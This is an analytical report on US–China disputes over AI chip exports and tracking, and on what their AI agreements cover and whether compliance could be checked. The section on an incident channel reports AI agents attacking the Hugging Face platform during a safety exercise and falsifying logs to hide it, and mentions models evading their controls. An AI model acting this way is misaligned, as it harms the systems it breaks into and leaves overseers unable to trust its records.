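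Ten days later the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the security risks of the H20 and hand over supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American export rules. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' call for tracking functions in exported chips. According to Geopolitechs' translation, the regulator also said that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". It didn't name the experts or describe a flaw in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to control them remotely.

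State media went further. A commentary the next day demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide ‘security proofs’ to regain trust*. Many foreign outlets attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, but China Media Project found that it had appeared only on the paper's social media account, in a chatty style and under a young editor's own name, so it carried less authority than a commentary in print. On 10 August an account linked to the state broadcaster added complaints unrelated to security, calling the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", as quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025).

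### Fewer orders for American chips

Chinese officials were meanwhile privately telling companies not to buy Nvidia chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials sent notices to a range of firms that summer, warning most strongly against using the H20 for government or national security work. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in September the CAC told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

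In November 2025 Reuters reported a broader instruction that new data centres with any state funding use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Trivium, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, wrote the same week that the vast majority of Chinese data centres take some state money. It also said that Beijing had not published the instruction as a regulation and could still let some foreign chips in.

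The next month President Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Nvidia expected Chinese customers to order more than a million. But in January 2026 Chinese customs blocked the chips, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when strictly necessary, according to Mediafax's *China a blocat cipurile Nvidia H200*, a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting. The authorities gave no public explanation.

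Some H200s reached China later. World Journal's *紐時：中國多家空殼公司 向Nvidia買H200晶片*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, puts the purchases in the tens of thousands, below the limit Washington had set. Beijing approved purchases sparingly, and H200 sales to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue up to July 2026. American licensing therefore doesn't explain most of the shortfall. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 altogether.

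### American restrictions in late 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips they don't own. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington considers likely smuggling routes, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*.

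Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports both those forecasts and the foreign ministry's reply. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of abusing export controls and "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries".

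China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States kept its new AI chip restrictions, but also asked it to settle the dispute through consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Two days later, the Chinese summary of the Xi–Trump meeting called for cooperation on AI safety and did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing was apparently willing to keep discussing AI risks during a dispute over chips.

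A House committee also approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That month prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly fooled an inspection by filling a site with dummy servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers, while the real servers were already in China.

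By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act was not yet law, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect the diversion of exported chips, though not necessarily by signal tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which would let the department choose periodic audits of the buyer's site instead. The committee's version also didn't require a remote off-switch.

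In March, the chip companies' trade association called the proposed tracking measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

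Two weeks after that report, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 2% of the chips Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026 alone.

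### Three Chinese objections

China can fairly object that chip tracking enforces export controls without restraining the United States. The US would require tracking for chips sent abroad, so China would learn nothing about chips inside the United States. The House Select Committee on China has said that the Chip Security Act is meant to stop the Communist Party from using American technology to speed up its AI development, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests that export checks could serve as a trial for later international agreements. But Chinese officials may be reluctant to accept a system for mutual restraint that began as a way to deny them chips.

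The fear of spying and sabotage is a separate objection. A chip can report its location without letting anyone switch it off remotely, although the CAC mentioned tracking and remote shutdown together. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence can't disable chips either. But it collects much more than location, including how heavily each chip is working and how much power it draws, and sends the data to a service Nvidia runs. Manufacturers would also have to update the chip's built-in software to add location checks, and a Chinese buyer would have to trust that the update did nothing else. The United States has kept Huawei equipment out of its telephone networks because of similar fears.

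A third objection is that controls hold back China's development, as in Guo's complaint about suppressing Chinese industry. China would object on these grounds even if every location check were perfectly accurate and private.

China's conduct suggests that fear of spying matters but isn't the only motive. That fear is consistent with its warnings, which were stronger for government work than for ordinary businesses, but less so with Beijing's anger over the November rule. A foreign company that rents chips to a Chinese customer can monitor the work or cut it off, yet China protested when Washington restricted the practice. The instruction to state-funded data centres also gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Security concerns and industrial policy both favour Chinese chips here, so outsiders can't easily tell how much weight Beijing gives to each.

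Some Chinese scientists have supported monitoring compute when the aim is safety. At the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in October 2023, Andrew Yao and other Chinese participants signed a statement that asked governments to monitor large data centres. They recommended that each government regulate its own industry. The group's later appeals for verification between states come closer to monitoring on equal terms, but they don't bind Beijing.

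### Would shared devices help?

Both countries could attach the same tracking device to their chips, built to the kind of public, jointly agreed design that Baker and colleagues suggest. The table compares such a device with the software Nvidia already uses.

| | Fleet Intelligence | A shared device |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs it | Nvidia | Both governments |
| Can outsiders read the code? | Yes, for the part on the customer's servers | Yes |
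| Who receives the data | The customer, through a service Nvidia runs | Both governments, under agreed rules |
| Who has to use it | Chip-rental companies outside the United States | Declared data centres in both countries |
| Can it switch chips off? | No | Not if it has no control over the chip or its power |

Equal use would largely answer the complaint about export controls if the United States also agreed not to use the data for sanctions or smuggling cases. An American government would find that hard to promise, because Congress wants tracking for those purposes.

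Openness would reduce the fear of spying, but publishing the code isn't enough. Fleet Intelligence is already partly open, but its data still go to an American company. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would reveal very little. It contacts a server without identifying itself, measures its distance from that server and reports only that it is in a permitted area. A shared device couldn't rule out a backdoor in the chip beside it, however, so China would have to inspect American chips more closely or use its own.

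The governments would also have to control the devices' secret keys jointly. If Nvidia issued the keys for American chips and Huawei issued them for Chinese ones, either government could ask its own company for duplicates and install them in decoys. Officials from both sides would need to be present when each device received its key.

*Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes a simpler check that needs no device. Inspectors would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner a day or two to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The tight deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country. Removing a few chips would cause little disruption, since data centres already replace broken ones (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips). Under an AI agreement, the owner could deliver the chips to an international agency's local office instead.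 China would probably resist handing over Huawei's newest chips, because foreign engineers could take them apart.

None of these designs would meet the objection about development. To meet it, Washington would have to ease its export controls or offer something else that Beijing valued as much.

### What changes when China makes its own chips

The United States can attach conditions to chips that it sells or rents out, but only if China wants the chips. A threat to withhold AI chips loses much of its force once China has stopped ordering them. Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, although Eastland reports that the company earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

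Foreign governments also lose information when Chinese companies switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Nvidia knows which serial numbers it sold and to whom, holds the records that identify each chip and can update its software. For Huawei's chips, the equivalent records are in China. The November rule may speed up this loss. Of the chips that Chinese companies use, those rented in Malaysia or Indonesia are among the easiest for Washington to observe, because the site, the operator and often the supplier are outside China. If the rule works, some of that computing will move to Chinese chips in China. Investors expected this, and shares in SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, rose by up to 9% the day after the announcement, according to The Business Times.

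The change won't be complete for years. Chinese companies still own many Nvidia chips, though people who bought smuggled chips are unlikely to connect them to a tracking service. Chinese chip factories also still depend on foreign machines. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important ones, expects to earn about a fifth of this year's revenue in China. The Match Act, another measure attached to the defence bill, would further restrict sales of such machines and require American permission to service some of those already in China. That would increase the pressure on China, but foreign engineers might visit its factories less often and learn less about what they produce.

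Beijing might accept monitoring more readily if the chips were Chinese, since it has less reason to fear a backdoor in a Huawei processor than in an American one. But Washington would then have to trust China more, because inspectors couldn't rely on Nvidia's sales records. They would have to record each chip's serial number before it left the Chinese factory. Until Beijing agrees to that, the number of chips with no record outside China will keep growing, and inspectors would later have to reconstruct the total from whatever records China chose to show them.

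## What have China and the United States agreed on AI, and can any of it be checked?

The Chinese and American governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, even while they argue over chips. They have made five sets of commitments or announcements since May 2024. In their published statements, they haven't defined which AI systems they mean, said what either side must report, set up a technical body or provided any way to check compliance.

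| Meeting | What both governments confirm | What only one government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They held talks on AI risks | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of substance |
| Beijing, May 2026 | They would start a dialogue on AI | US: a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
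| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | US: an agreement to say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | They discussed cooperation on AI | US: humans must be involved in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" will follow |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In its summary, the US side called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested against US restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

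Biden and Xi went further in Lima that November, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this commitment in nearly the same words, so there is little doubt that they agreed to it.

The two governments didn't explain what human control requires. A president might have ten minutes to decide on a launch, using a warning from one computer program and a list of options from another. A human would still make the final decision, but inspectors would have to examine nuclear command systems to check how much the programs had shaped it, and neither government would allow that. The promise of human control was also easy to make, since neither government had said it wanted a machine to decide.

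### The dialogue and the incident channel

Little more happened until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to stop non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirming only that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". Keeping powerful models from non-state actors would be awkward for Chinese companies that release open-weight models.

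Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University, suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

Xi's visit to Washington that September produced the most concrete results so far. In a fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Mint reported that China's foreign ministry also announced both, as part of an eight-point consensus. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super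 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would tell the other.

According to the White House fact sheet, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and kept using "artificial intelligence". The White House seems to have overstated the agreement on this term, so its other claims about what Xi accepted also need Chinese confirmation.

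The choice of word could affect what an agreement covers. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with his own term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Under that definition, the incident channel might cover no system in use today, but under Trump's it could cover anything from a chatbot to a targeting system.

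Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said the two countries also planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. This exchange would be easier to check than most of the other proposals, at least for open-weight models. American testers could repeat a Chinese company's tests on the published weights, as CAISI did with one of DeepSeek's. For closed models, each side would have to trust the other's results or arrange access.

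### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, which would have quite different effects. The table compares them with Xi's remarks as reported by the state news agency Xinhua.

| Wording | A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | Drones that choose targets after a commander orders the attack |
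|---|---|---|
| Bessent: humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Banned | Banned |
| Bessent: AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed | Unclear |
| Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a human | Allowed | Allowed |
| Xi: AI "always remains under human control" | Depends on what control means | Depends on what control means |

Bessent almost certainly did not mean the first version literally, because American and Chinese warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The third version would constrain armed forces very little, because a general who ordered an attack would satisfy it even if software then chose every target.

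Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows Xinhua's report. This appeal for cooperation didn't mention the armed forces. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), in the Chinese foreign ministry's account Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

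Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. China's 2025 white paper already says weapons must remain under human control, so he would have conceded little. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

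Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He argued that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to decide what "involved" means.

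Even a precise rule would be hard to check. Each military would keep the records of who approved an attack and have good reasons not to show them to its rival. As with a no-first-use pledge, clear evidence of a violation might come only during a war.

Trump made a broader claim at the White House on 20 November: "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no details of the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

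### What an incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why company reporting comes first. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act with little supervision) using OpenAI models attacked the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. OpenAI says the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but that it didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington might have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for a week.

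California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state government, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Because the reports go to the state, the federal government might not learn of an incident quickly. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. The Chinese government might therefore learn of a cyberattack sooner than the US federal government would. But the Chinese rule is about cybersecurity, so it might not cover a model that behaved dangerously without breaching a network.

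The threshold for notice is harder to agree on. Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A model that evaded its controls on its developer's computers would meet neither, although the evasion could be an early warning of something worse.

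Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. A government has reason to report an accident that the other side might mistake for an attack, but not to give notice of an attack it ordered. The victim of an attack could still use the channel to ask who was responsible. Sisson says that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

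A useful notice would include when the incident began, which systems it affected and how to stop it. These details could reveal an unfixed software flaw or how capable a secret model is. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if it protects sensitive information well enough. The governments could agree on a short form that leaves out the model's design and training, and promise not to use the contents for sanctions or cyberattacks. Neither could easily check whether the other kept this promise.

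The closest treaty precedent is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated after Chernobyl. China joined the following year. Members must promptly warn any country that a radioactive release could endanger, and the treaty lists what they must report. The Soviet Union had said nothing about Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation, so a government that hides a large accident can expect others to find out.

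AI incidents that cross a border can be partly checked in the same way, because the victim can examine its own computers. Tracing the attack to a particular company may be much harder, since AI agents can act through machines in several countries. If a dangerous model never leaves its developer's data centre, the other government may have to rely on the notice or on its spies.

### What happened to the military hotlines

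A channel also works only if somebody answers. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, China suspended the military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since.

In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart that day. China's defence ministry replied that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talking.

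Putting civilian officials in charge of the AI channel might not protect it from suspension. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China also suspended talks on climate change, illegal drugs and cross-border crime, much as it halted the arms control talks in 2024. A test-ban monitoring station, by contrast, keeps sending data unless China interrupts it.

Military contacts have improved recently. The two defence ministers agreed in October 2025 to set up communication channels, and in August 2026 two senior regional commanders held the first in-person talks at that level in two years. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, after the September summit, both governments said they would speed up work on crisis communications. A working group on crisis communication and prevention met for the first time in Washington on 2–3 November to help prepare a memorandum.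 The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

The memorandum could help the AI channel by setting out who answers, how quickly, and whether the line stays open during a dispute. An outsider could partly test such a rule, because either side can make a practice call and record whether anyone answers, though this wouldn't show that the person who answered was telling the truth.

### Would either government slow down?

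Weeks before Xi's September visit, Trump asked American companies not to slow down on AI, so that the United States would keep its lead over China. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he then wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also". He more likely meant that he wanted no new restrictions than that he wanted a freeze, since he had just asked companies not to slow down.

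Xi's public remarks don't confirm that he shares this position. In Washington he said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control. That is compatible with either slowing down or continuing at full speed. In its September statement about Trump's terminology, the Chinese foreign ministry called for deeper exchanges and consensus in light of new developments, but it didn't commit China to either course.

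In Shenzhen the two leaders differed more clearly on international rules. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that "we have to watch" the technology. Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. China can support such rules without agreeing to slow AI development, since common standards might cover only how companies test their models.

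The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced the day after the summit need not contradict his speech there, because he may accept a deal between two governments while rejecting rules written by a larger group. But Bessent also says American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that is hard to reconcile with a limit that would let China catch up. Some members of Congress want to go much further than the administration. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

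Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Much of their time may go to tariffs, because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times. China also wants to stop further chip controls. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reported that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised an action plan for the whole relationship and greater cooperation on AI. A joint text in Miami that included Bessent's sentence about military decisions would at least settle whether China had agreed to it.
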